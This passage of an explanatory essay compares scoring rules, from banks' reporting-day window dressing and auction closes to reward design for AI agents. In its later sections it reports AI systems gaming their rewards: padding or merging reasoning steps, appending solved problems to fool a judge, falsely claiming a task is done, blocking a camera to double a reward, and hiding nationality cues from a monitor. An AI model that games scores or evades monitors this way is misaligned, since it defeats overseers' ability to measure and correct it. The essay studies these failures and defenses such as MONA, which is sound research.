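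If every trade had equal weight, a trader who wants to buy 100 shares could split the order into 100 trades and have it counted 100 times. Splitting gains nothing if each trade's weight is proportional to its size. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffie and Dworczak prove that when the designer can't detect or prevent splitting, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is the best choice among weighted averages that are right on average.

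A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is vulnerable to a trader who does most of her buying in the last minute, because that minute then gets most of the weight. A time-weighted average gives each minute equal weight, but a tiny trade can set the price for a quiet minute.

The right window for an agent's score depends on what the owner wants to know. If she is about to sell the shop, its state on 31 December matters, and including July's figures makes the score a worse measure of that. If she wants to know how well the agent ran the shop all year, the average is what she wanted to measure anyway, so using it involves no trade-off.

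### Banks on reporting day

Bank regulation is an example of that second kind. Regulators require the world's most important banks to hold extra capital, based on a score that estimates how much damage each bank's failure would do. The score has used figures from a single date, and the 2025 assessment by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, still relied on data from the end of banks' 2024 financial years. A bank can therefore lower its requirement by shrinking for a few days around the reporting date, a practice regulators call window dressing.

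According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the committee found sizeable adjustments around the year-end, especially in derivatives, and attributed about half of the contractions it observed to window dressing. Three industry groups that represent banks, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, said in their response to the proposed reform that they didn't believe it rested on robust evidence of such behaviour. Some of the falls may also happen because banks' customers want less borrowing or trading at the end of December, rather than because of the rule.

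Under a separate limit on borrowing, European banks that reported a quarter-end figure have tended to cut their short-term borrowing at quarter-end by much more than US banks, which report daily averages. The two groups also differ in other ways, but the timing is hard to explain without the reporting rule.

How often the regulator takes a reading matters as much as the decision to average. If a bank cuts its derivatives by €10 billion for the last week of the year, the year-end figure falls by the full €10 billion, an average of twelve month-ends by about €0.8 billion, and a daily average by €0.2 billion. If the bank instead made the same cut for one day at the end of every month, the month-end average would fall by the full €10 billion, but the daily average would fall by only €0.3 billion.

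The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing by banks on 16 October 2026. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee considered month-end, quarter-end and daily averages and preferred daily ones. A proposed US rule would replace the 31 December snapshot with daily or monthly averages, according to the consultancy page Onepoint's *Basel III Endgame*. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules on the extra capital required of global systemically important banks (GSIBs).

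Averaging over time helps most when keeping up the appearance of a good result takes the same work as achieving it. Daily averages suit banks unusually well because a bank can only lower its score by staying smaller for most of the year, which makes it less dangerous. Similarly, an agent that is checked every day can only pass by keeping the shop's shelves clean, which is what the owner wants. But the agent that edits the file with the bank balance can keep the edit in place all year, and the owner gains nothing from it.

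### Why India moved the other way

In August 2026, Polymarket adopted an average, while India's exchanges replaced theirs with a closing auction for their most important shares. An average and an auction protect a price in different ways, so the two changes aren't contradictory.

Averaging readings over time forces a manipulator to keep up the push or make it much larger. An auction pools many people's orders at one moment, so she has to outweigh all of them at once. Averaging is weak when a push lasts, or when a trader can afford to keep going, as SEBI alleges Jane Street did against India's half-hour average. But if few orders arrive at the auction, a trader may need only one large order, while the old average would at least have made her trade for longer.

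The auction also lets index funds trade at exactly the closing price, as SEBI intended. A longer average would have widened the gap between the prices they trade at and the benchmark, which is the problem that troubled users of the currency fix.

Polymarket couldn't easily have made the same choice. India's exchanges run the market in the shares, so they can halt ordinary trading and collect orders. Bitcoin trades around the clock on many exchanges that Polymarket doesn't control, and a new contract ends every five minutes. Polymarket's bettors also don't need to buy Bitcoin at the settlement price, so using an average has little downside for them. Other venues differ in a similar way. Dai and colleagues note that Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its Nasdaq-100 index settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, while CME's hourly contracts settle on a VWAP over the last 30 seconds or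 minute.

The two defences can work together, and India still uses a fifteen-minute average to set the limits within which its auction price must fall.

Polymarket already took its single closing price from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges by taking medians. Moving the price on one exchange could still move the combined price, because traders who see Bitcoin rise on Binance immediately buy it wherever it is still cheap, and the other exchanges follow within moments. Combining sources protects a price only if moving one source doesn't move the others. The shop's owner would make the same mistake if she checked the closing balance on the bank's website, in its app and on a printed statement, because the loan raises all three. She would find the loan only by checking what the shop owes.

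## Does it help to hide or postpone the moment of scoring?

Hiding the moment of scoring stops agents from saving all their effort for the last second. But for an agent that maximises its expected score, one reading at a random time gives the same incentive as the average of all the readings, with much more noise. A check some time after the episode ends can expose a last-minute gain that fades, provided the agent can't act again before the check.

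### An auction that might close early

A random close, like those in Hong Kong and India, deters late orders only if the risk of missing the auction outweighs the benefit of waiting. Mastrolia and Xu (2024), in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design*, calculated how large that risk must be. Their model auction lasts ten steps. Ordinary traders arrive at random, and the closing price is roughly the average of the prices they submit. Before the auction starts, a single strategic seller chooses when to enter. Entering later lets her see more of the other orders first, so with a fixed close she always waits for the tenth step.

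In an example based on Apple's share price, a well-informed seller expects a profit of 2.45 if she enters the auction at the ninth step and 2.68 if she enters at the tenth. Waiting earns her about 10% more, so a 9% chance of missing the auction would cancel the benefit. According to Mastrolia and Xu, a seller who underestimates the share's value enters at the ninth step once the chance of the auction closing one step early reaches about 8%.

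The closing price becomes only slightly more accurate. The average squared gap between it and the share's true value falls by less than 1%, from 3.67 to 3.64. Most of this improvement appears even with a 7% chance of an early close. The seller still waits for the tenth step in that case, so the improvement presumably comes from auctions that close without her misjudged order. With a 50% chance of an early close, the gap is larger than with no randomness.

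The model has no rival strategic traders, and the seller holds no derivative that would give her a reason to distort the price. If she knows what the share is worth, her late order makes the closing price more accurate, so the exchange would want her to wait. Mastrolia and Xu also tried a fee that rises the later a trader enters, and with that fee a random close was almost never worth using.

The seller moves her trading to the last step that is certain to count, rather than spreading it evenly through the auction. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, saw the same thing in a laboratory, where 216 students bid for items in groups of three. The table shows when experienced bidders began to bid seriously, meaning that the median bid came close to the item's value to the bidder.

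| When the auction could end | Serious bidding began |
|---|---|
| After stage 6 only | Stage 6 |
| After stage 5 or 6, with equal chances | Stage 5 |
| After any stage, with a 5% chance after the first | Stage 1 |

A 5% risk was enough to bring bids forward partly because the winner paid only the second-highest bid, so bidders lost almost nothing by revealing their full valuation at once. Starting a push earlier usually means keeping up the extra effort for longer, so it may take a larger risk to bring one forward.

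The random endings didn't change who won or how much they paid. By the end of the sessions, about 90% of items under each of the three rules went to the bidder who valued them most. But late bids in these auctions were honest, so the experiment doesn't test whether a random ending protects a price from manipulation.

A random ending can also cut off useful activity. Two linked blockchains, Polkadot and Kusama, used auctions with random endings until 2024. Across 70 of these auctions, the winning bids on Polkadot averaged about 84% of what would have won at the end of the full period, and those on Kusama averaged about 78%.

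A designer could instead extend an agent's run whenever the scored quantity jumps near the end. Amazon's auctions once used a similar rule, continuing until ten minutes had passed without a bid, and they attracted much less late bidding than eBay's, which had a fixed deadline. *An Experimental Analysis of Ending Rules in Internet Auctions* reports that the ending rule alone produced this difference in a controlled experiment. With an extension, the shop's agent would have to keep paying for its loan or let the balance fall. But an agent that earns more from a longer run might trigger extensions on purpose.

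### Cooperation without a known last round

An uncertain ending helps more when the problem is that players stop cooperating, because backward induction starts from a known last round. Dal Bó (2005) tested this on 390 students in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. In each round, a player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Some pairs knew they would play exactly four rounds. For others, a die roll after each round gave a three-in-four chance of continuing, which also gives four rounds on average.

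In the fourth round, 35% of players cooperated when the game might continue, compared with 11% when they knew it was the last round. The first-round rates were 46% and 35%, so an uncertain ending increased cooperation from the start, though most players still defected.

An uncertain end sustains cooperation only if the expected value of future cooperation outweighs the gain from defecting now. With a one-in-two chance of another round, lasting cooperation is theoretically possible under one of the two payoff tables that Dal Bó used but not under the other. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds under the first and 3% under the second. In the shop and café example, if each stops paying after the other defaults, a business that withholds its £50 for the leaflet gains £10 that month but loses £30 in every later month. They can sustain the arrangement as long as the chance of another month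 is always at least one in four.

The effect may depend on how quickly players can respond. In experiments where they could change their move at any moment, cooperation was higher with a fixed ending, possibly because a partner could retaliate almost at once.

### Inspections on a published calendar

Taking many readings doesn't help if everyone knows when they will happen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particulate pollution only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

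Pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on measured days. The gap was over 7% in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero in counties where the air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a site stopped measuring. Cities were also 10% more likely on measured days to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. This suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions, which they had reason to do because the EPA penalises whole counties.

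Some of the legal limits apply to averages of three years of readings. Polluters still had an incentive to clean up for a day, because they could tell which days would count. Random dates would prevent this, but the EPA chose a fixed calendar because a random one would have been harder to administer. Daily measurement would also leave no unmonitored days, but by the EPA's 1993 estimates it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day.

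Secrecy also fails if the people being inspected control the instrument. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped working when local governments expected bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas showed a similar pattern. An AI agent that can see the scoring program request its bank balance, or can delay the request, has the same opportunity.

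### Does secrecy work on an agent that ignores risk?

A designer can hide how much each task counts, as well as when it is scored. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants an agent to work on two tasks, when only the agent knows which is easier for it. If the employer publishes how much each task pays, the agent concentrates on the easier one. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random which task will pay more, and tell the agent only after the work is done.

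Suppose one of two tasks will pay £3 a unit and the other £1, and each is equally likely to be the better-paid one. An agent that does ten units of one task earns either £30 or £10, while one that does five units of each earns £20 for certain. Both earn £20 on average, so only a risk-averse agent has a reason to split its work between the tasks.

Risk also makes secrecy expensive, because the employer has to pay the agent more to bear it. For every secret scheme in the model, some published scheme gets the same total effort with less risk to the agent. Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy is worse than publishing the rates if the agent has no private knowledge, if it isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't much need it to balance its effort across tasks. Secrecy can be better when, for example, the agent is very risk-averse and the employer can measure its work accurately.

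Standard reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its expected total reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a certain £20 to an even chance of £30 or £10. The mechanism in this model therefore wouldn't work on it. The same applies to a hidden date. If $x_t$ is the reading on day $t$ and the owner picks the scoring day $\tau$ at random from $T$ days, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_\tau] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[x_t]$$

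The expected score on a hidden, randomly chosen day equals the expected average over the whole period, so the two rules reward the same behaviour. A three-day loan of £5,000 has a 3-in-365 chance of being in the shop's account on the chosen day, so it adds about £41 to the expected score, hardly more than its £40 fee. Neither rule protects against a lasting edit to the balance file.

### The noise in one random day

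Scoring an agent on one random day saves work because the owner inspects the shop only once, but that day may be unusually good or bad. Suppose one agent makes an average operating profit of £110 a day and another makes £100, and each agent's daily profit typically differs from its average by £50. The owner picks a random day for each agent separately.

| Days checked | Typical error in one agent's score | Chance that the better agent scores higher |
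|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | 56% |
| 12 | £14 | 69% |
| 52 | £6 | 86% |
| All 365 | None | 100% |

With one reading, the owner does only slightly better than chance. For the same reason, training that compares several attempts at the same task would often reinforce the worse attempt. Scoring every attempt on the same hidden day helps if the weather or a holiday affects them all alike.

Random checks also make rare gaming look very successful when the two fall on the same day. If every run includes one three-day loan, about one run in 122 will have the extra £5,000 on the chosen day, and training would reinforce everything the agent did in that run. These accidents average out only over many runs, so training needs more runs to get a clear signal.

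### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Many training methods already treat the future as if the run might stop at any time. They multiply the reward at step $n$ by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, give a proof of an older result about this. Suppose a run stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. Step $n$ then takes place with probability $\gamma^n$, so if $N$ is the last step,

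$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N} r_n\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n\right]$$

The left side is the expected undiscounted reward in a run that stops at random, and the right side is the expected discounted reward in a run that never stops. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the randomly stopped run lasts 100 steps on average. Ribera Borrell and colleagues stress that the two sides are equal only in expectation, so a single randomly stopped run can give a very different total.

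Under this rule the shop's agent can't tell which day will be the last, so it has no reason to run down its stock in December in particular. It still gives too little weight to the distant future. With a 1% chance of stopping each day, a pound earned 100 days from now is worth only about 37p to the agent, so it may neglect the freezer's annual service all year round.

Random stopping changes final-state scoring more fundamentally. If $\varphi(s_N)$ is the score for the state in which the run happens to stop, its expected value is

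$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s_N)] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s_n)]$$

If an episode can end at random after any step, the agent's expected score is a weighted average of the scores for every state along the way. Scoring only the last state therefore gives the agent the same incentives as scoring the whole trajectory. Early states get the most weight because more runs reach them.

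If such runs last 365 days on average, about a tenth stop within 38 days and one in twenty lasts about three years or more. Many would be too short to show whether an investment paid off. A designer could instead end every run between day 300 and day 365, but then the agent knows when the run might start to end and that day 365 must be the last. The loan costs £40 for three days, so keeping it throughout that period costs about £880 and guarantees an extra £5,000 in the account when the run stops. Bidders in the auctions responded the same way, starting as soon as the auction might end.

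### Checking again after the run

When a manipulated result is temporary, its later reversal is evidence of the manipulation. For example, share prices fell back the morning after manipulators had pushed up the close. But if the score were simply moved to the next morning, the manipulator could push the price up then instead. A later check works best when the agent has stopped acting.

Suppose the agent's run ends on 31 December, but the owner scores the bank balance on 31 March. The three-day loan now lowers the score by £40, because the shop repays it on 3 January. A loan that lasts until the check would cost about £1,230 at the same daily rate, roughly thirty times as much, but would still raise the balance by about £3,770 after the fee. The delay therefore reduces the gain from borrowing but doesn't remove it. Subtracting what the shop owes from the balance would remove the gain on any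 scoring date.

If the agent keeps running the shop until it is scored in March, it can wait until 30 March to borrow. Executive pay has had a similar problem. Companies often pay managers in shares that they can sell only after several years, when the shares vest. Alex Edmans and colleagues reported in 2018 that companies release more good news in months when the chief executive's shares vest. The news briefly raises the share price, and the executive tends to sell soon afterwards. Companies had set the vesting months years earlier, so current events are unlikely to explain the timing. Deferring the pay had created a new date to game. Shares that vest only after the executive has left would give her less opportunity to time the news.

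Companies can also claw back pay they have already awarded. US rules adopted in 2022 require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on wrong figures if the company has to restate its accounts. This deters false reporting, but a manager who reaches a profit target by cutting research has reported a real profit, so the company has nothing to correct. A similar rule would not catch the shop's borrowing, because its closing balance was accurate even though it included the £5,000 loan.

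### Estimating the harm instead of waiting for it

A designer who understands the business can estimate the later damage and deduct it at once. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does this in SMB Bench, a simulation in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. The simulation lasts 90 days and grades the agent once, at the end, on the change in the value of the business.

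Two deductions are meant to prevent gaming at the end of the quarter. The final score gives no credit for stock that the business is unlikely to sell before it spoils. If customers have cut their orders because the agent failed to deliver enough, the score also subtracts 30% of the price of the orders the business stands to lose over the next 28 days. For example, if missed deliveries have reduced orders by $100 a day, the deduction is $840. This deduction applies even if the agent misses deliveries only in the last week.

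This gives an immediate score with some of the protection of a later check, but it depends on a good forecast. The simulation's designers wrote the rules for how customers respond, while the owner of a real shop would have to guess. The score also leaves out any harm after the 28 days. Every run used the same deductions, so the results can't show how much gaming the deductions prevented.

The results show that scoring an agent on delayed harm doesn't ensure that it will recognise the harm. In 323 runs of the simulation, customers ordered less after poor deliveries. The agent could prevent shortages by buying emergency supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The models connected the falling orders to their own missed deliveries in writing in only 69 runs, and they extended this protection to every customer within three days in just 12 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus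 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 of one run and didn't turn on the protection until day 71.

Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, partly by having it continue from situations saved from earlier runs. On a business it hadn't seen, the trained model withdrew customers' protection once a quarter on average, down from 5.8 times. It lost more than $10,000 in 8% of quarters, down from 25%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the rise could be due to chance.

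### Slower feedback and unclear credit

Waiting for a later result is harder outside a simulator. Adding 90 days to a simulated year takes about a quarter more computing, but a company that updates a real agent every week would make about a dozen updates before the first 90-day result arrived. By then the agent might behave quite differently from the version that earned the score.

Postponing the score also makes it harder to tell what caused the result. An agent in SMB Bench can use its tools up to 60 times a morning, or 5,400 times in a quarter, and receives one final score. It gets no timely feedback on the steps in between, a problem that *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds in most agent tasks. A longer wait gives customers, suppliers and luck more time to affect the result.

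Some newer methods go back over the run once the outcome is known. *RELACE* (2026) calculates how likely the same model is to choose each of the agent's actions, first with the information available at the time and then with the final observation added. The change in likelihood helps estimate how much credit the action deserves. The method works on both failed and successful runs and doesn't require the agent to act again.

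The result still depends on which outcome the designer adds. If it is the bank balance on 31 December, the score may credit the loan with the extra £5,000. If it is the balance on 3 January, after the shop has repaid the loan, the loan's only remaining effect is the £40 fee.

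## Does scoring the whole run bring its own gaming?

Scoring every step creates new ways to game the score. It can reveal harm that an agent repairs before the end, but it lets the agent collect points along the way without finishing the job. The available shortcuts depend on how the designer combines the step scores and whether the overseer can tell a good step from one that only looks good.

### What the final state leaves out

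The *CrossEnv* formula deducts nothing from an agent that makes a customer's calendar public to book a trip and then makes it private again. If the formula used the largest share of constraints violated at any step, instead of the share at the end, the agent would lose 0.05 whether or not it restored the calendar. A judge that reads the whole run can also catch false statements to customers.

The final state may also reflect little of an early choice. In *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 model carried out 29,982 simulated field surveys, choosing its equipment at the start of each and keeping it throughout. It earned an average final reward of 0.930 with equipment that suited the terrain and slightly more, 0.951, with the wrong equipment. The total reward over the whole survey was higher with the right equipment, at 3.26 compared with 1.90, because it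 included the results of scans along the way.

The final reward in this task has no direct penalty for the wrong equipment, so it was bound to miss some of the damage. The simulator also picked the terrain after the agent had chosen its equipment, so the wrong equipment could be bad luck. The whole-run total measures how much harm the choice did, but not whether it was a foolish choice when the agent made it.

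Step scores can also speed up learning. In a toy simulation from the same study, an agent made one or more independent decisions in each run. When it received only a total score at the end, it needed 240 runs to reach 90% accuracy with one decision per run, and 1,312 runs with thirty-two. When each decision had its own score, it needed 240 runs in both cases.

### Points without progress

The best-known failures of step-by-step rewards are older than language-model agents. In a 1998 study by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it was not penalised for moving away from its goal.

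In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

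The shaping rule from Ng and colleagues would have fixed the bicycle's reward by penalizing every move away from the goal. It wouldn't have helped with the boat, because the boat's original reward came from hitting targets, and they proved that the rule leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged. A final-state score is safer for the boat. Scoring it only on its finishing position would have worked, since nothing it does in the lagoon improves that position.

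Both agents gain more the longer the run lasts, whereas a trader who manipulates a closing price needs only the last few seconds of trading. Neither agent would have a reason to change its behavior if told that scoring had moved to an earlier date.

### Adding up or averaging

One way to stop an agent from earning more by going on longer is to average the step scores. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A learned judge reads the record of a run, gives the whole run a score $S$ and gives each of its $N$ steps a score $s_k$. The reward is

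$$R = S + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k$$

A step that completes part of the task scores 0.15, and a routine step on the right path scores 0. A harmful mistake scores −0.15, and so does claiming that an incomplete task is finished. Undoing a mistake scores only 0.05, so an agent can't gain points by making harmful mistakes and then fixing them.

Averaging changes which extra steps are worth taking. If a run of $N$ steps has an average of $m$, one more step with a score of $s$ changes the average to

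$$m + \frac{s-m}{N+1}$$

If a run's score is the sum of its step scores, any further step that scores above zero raises it, whereas an average rises only if the new step scores above the average so far.

Suppose a task has five parts. Three are easy and take one step each. The other two take four steps each, and three of those four are routine. The agent ends the run with a report, which is routine if the task is complete.

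| What the agent does | Steps | Sum of step scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the easy parts, then falsely claims to be done | 4 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Finishes all five parts | 12 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

The agent gets a higher sum by finishing but a higher average by stopping early, even after the penalty for the false claim. With the weight of 2, stopping early gains it 0.025. In practice, the score for the whole run should easily outweigh that gain, provided the judge notices that two parts are missing.

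When a run is going badly, the agent has the opposite incentive, to add steps. If it has taken two routine steps and made one harmful mistake, its average score is −0.05. Three more routine steps would raise the average to −0.025 without fixing the mistake. The judge gives −0.05 to a step that pointlessly repeats an earlier one, so the extra steps have to look like part of the task.

In one experiment with presentation software, adding the step average raised an agent's success rate on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's score to that step's reward. Across two models and three kinds of software, the change in success rate ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 percentage points. The researchers capped training runs at 15 steps, which left little room for padding.

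### Learned judges of single steps

Judging each step of a piece of work is called process supervision, and a model trained to do it is a process reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one common form of the reward. If $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct, according to the judge, then

$$r_t = \log q_t$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. If a solution has ten steps and the judge rates each 95% likely to be correct, the total is $10 \log 0.95$, about the same as for a single step rated at 60%. The agent would score higher by making one leap that the judge rates at 70%.

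In experiments with mathematical problems, models have both padded their solutions and made leaps in reasoning. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps the judge marked correct and 60% to the judge's verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to split simple arithmetic into extra steps, and a problem that took it 19 steps early in training later took 39.

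If each version contains one wrong step, padding raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39 and raises the reward by only about 0.01. But when every attempt at a problem receives the same verdict, small differences in reward determine which attempts training reinforces.

When the scoring rule divided each step's score by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step. That step scored 1, whereas each step of a correct ten-step solution would have scored 0.1.

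The most damaging trick worked even on a judge that read the whole solution and gave one verdict. The model attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem at the end that it could already solve. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full marks, while the model's accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. Under that rule, they trained a model on the final verdict of a judge that explained its check of every step. The model solved 47.4% of problems across six tests, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the known correct answers. So a judge's check of the steps can be useful even when the designer awards no points for them.

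Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame adding up the step scores for a related failure. Their judge tended to give high scores to steps in which the model thought about a problem, and the model learned to think without solving anything. They replaced the sum with the score of the worst step:

$$\min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$$

When a run is scored by its lowest step score, padding it with extra steps can't raise the result. With this change, training on step rewards worked about as well as training on final-answer checks and took 30% as many training steps. Adding a small share of rewards for correct final answers reduced the gaming further. But an agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to take a bad one, and Cheng and colleagues also saw models cut their answers to a single step or none.

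| How the designer combines step scores | When an extra step raises the total score | Shortcut it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | When it scores above zero | Repeating whatever scores |
| Average | When it scores above the average so far | Stopping after the easy part, or padding a poor run |
| Worst step | Never | Doing as little as possible |
| Sum of log probabilities | Never | Merging many steps into one |

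Other judges have rewarded mere repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained to write critiques began to repeat the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes a judge that checks for repeated attempts to fix a fault. An agent can pass this check by running the same test command several times. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every component a designer adds to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

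Judges differ greatly in how far an agent can exploit them. Wan and colleagues trained agents on the verdicts of different judges and checked the same runs with programmed rules. Under a judge called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points during training, but the pass rate measured by the rules rose by only 5.1. Under SeekJudge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5. These gaps aren't all gaming, because the rules make mistakes too. On a separate set of runs, the rules and another judge disagreed 71 times, and a human reviewer sided with the judge in 48 of those cases.

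### Approval instead of outcomes

Even with a reward at every step, an agent can do something now in order to earn a reward several steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest total of immediate and expected future reward. MONA instead favours the action that maximises

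$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

On 30 December the shop's agent borrows £5,000 because it expects a higher score the next day. If the owner trained it with MONA, using one-day steps, the score on the 31st would give it no reason to borrow on the 30th. It would borrow only if the owner thought a loan would help the business. She could also approve the freezer's service in December, because her estimate can include what happens after the run ends. But MONA wouldn't prevent a loan on the 31st, because the borrowing and the scoring would fall within the same step.

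Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of thorough ones.

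In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered it, but learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions but not those of the MONA model, which did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

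The last setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the run once it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera first, then push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original study's released data, that the ordinarily trained agent did this in 91.5% of runs. The agent trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never did this, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

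MONA gives up some of the measured reward almost by definition, because training no longer optimises the total. In the loan and camera settings, the lost reward came from behaviour the designers didn't want. But an agent trained this way would also struggle to learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

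The protection also requires that the approval not depend on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model learned to hint at nationality again, because its hints influenced the copy's decision.

Less is known about MONA with an imperfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera setting with a learned one and saw no hacking, but in the best run the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents in these pilots for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so they had little chance to learn either the task or the hack.

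### A final score with limits along the way

A designer can instead reward only the final result and use the steps to enforce limits, which give the agent no extra reward to collect. *Lean4AgenticRL* adds programmed checks of this kind to its step judge to catch repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks give each step a score of either −1 or 0.

An agent may find a breach worthwhile if the penalty is only a few points. The *CrossEnv* formula subtracts 0.05 for leaving the calendar public, while completing every part of the task can add 0.85, so an agent that can't make the booking any other way scores higher by breaking the rule.

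Multiplying the scores removes that trade. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a user asks for something before the agent has the tool to do it. The agent should wait, then act when the tool arrives. The reward is

$$z = \text{no\_write} \times \text{consequence}$$

where "no_write" is 1 if the agent changes no records while it waits and 0 otherwise, and "consequence" is a score from 0 to 1 for making the right call afterwards. Waiting earns nothing by itself, and a good call later can't make up for an unauthorised change. Training one of Nvidia's Nemotron models this way raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 40.8% to 45.2%. Gemma already made no changes about 97% of the time while it waited, and the same training raised its accuracy only from 11.0% to 13.5%.

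The same study used overriding penalties for an agent that manages its own memory, so an agent that wipes the memory scores −1 regardless of what else it did well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a reward design for writing code that reverses the condition, counting the quality of the reasoning only if the program runs correctly.

Overriding penalties can work even when checks miss many breaches. Suppose the shop would honestly close the year with £20,000, and a secret loan would raise that by £4,960 after the fee. If the owner discovers the loan with probability $p$ and then sets the score to zero, borrowing pays only if

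$$(1-p) \times 24{,}960 > 20{,}000$$

She therefore needs to catch only about one loan in five. If she just subtracted the £5,000 from the balance, she would have to catch more than 99% of loans to remove the incentive.

Limits also leave gaps. If the owner allows debts of up to £1,000, the agent can still borrow £1,000 on 30 December. A limit also applies only while the run lasts, so it gives the agent no reason to order stock for January.

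### When the overseer can't judge a step

| Design | What the overseer must do | If the overseer can't judge a step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each step | Score all steps on a consistent scale | The agent learns steps that look good |
| Worst step | Recognise any bad step | A missed error costs nothing, and one false alarm ruins a good run |
| MONA | Predict whether a step will help, without seeing the result | Harmful steps that look useful earn approval, and the agent doesn't learn good steps that look strange |
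| Final score with limits | Judge the result and detect each breach | Missed breaches cost nothing, and false alarms punish honest runs |

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but even small steps can be hard for a learned judge to evaluate. Wan and colleagues tested their judge on 5,634 steps that people had labelled, about 500 of them wrong. The judge found 33% of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were wrong. Wan and colleagues had deliberately kept difficult cases, so the judge would probably do better on ordinary work. Rahman and colleagues found that their judge missed more errors as solutions grew longer, so padding also helped to hide mistakes.

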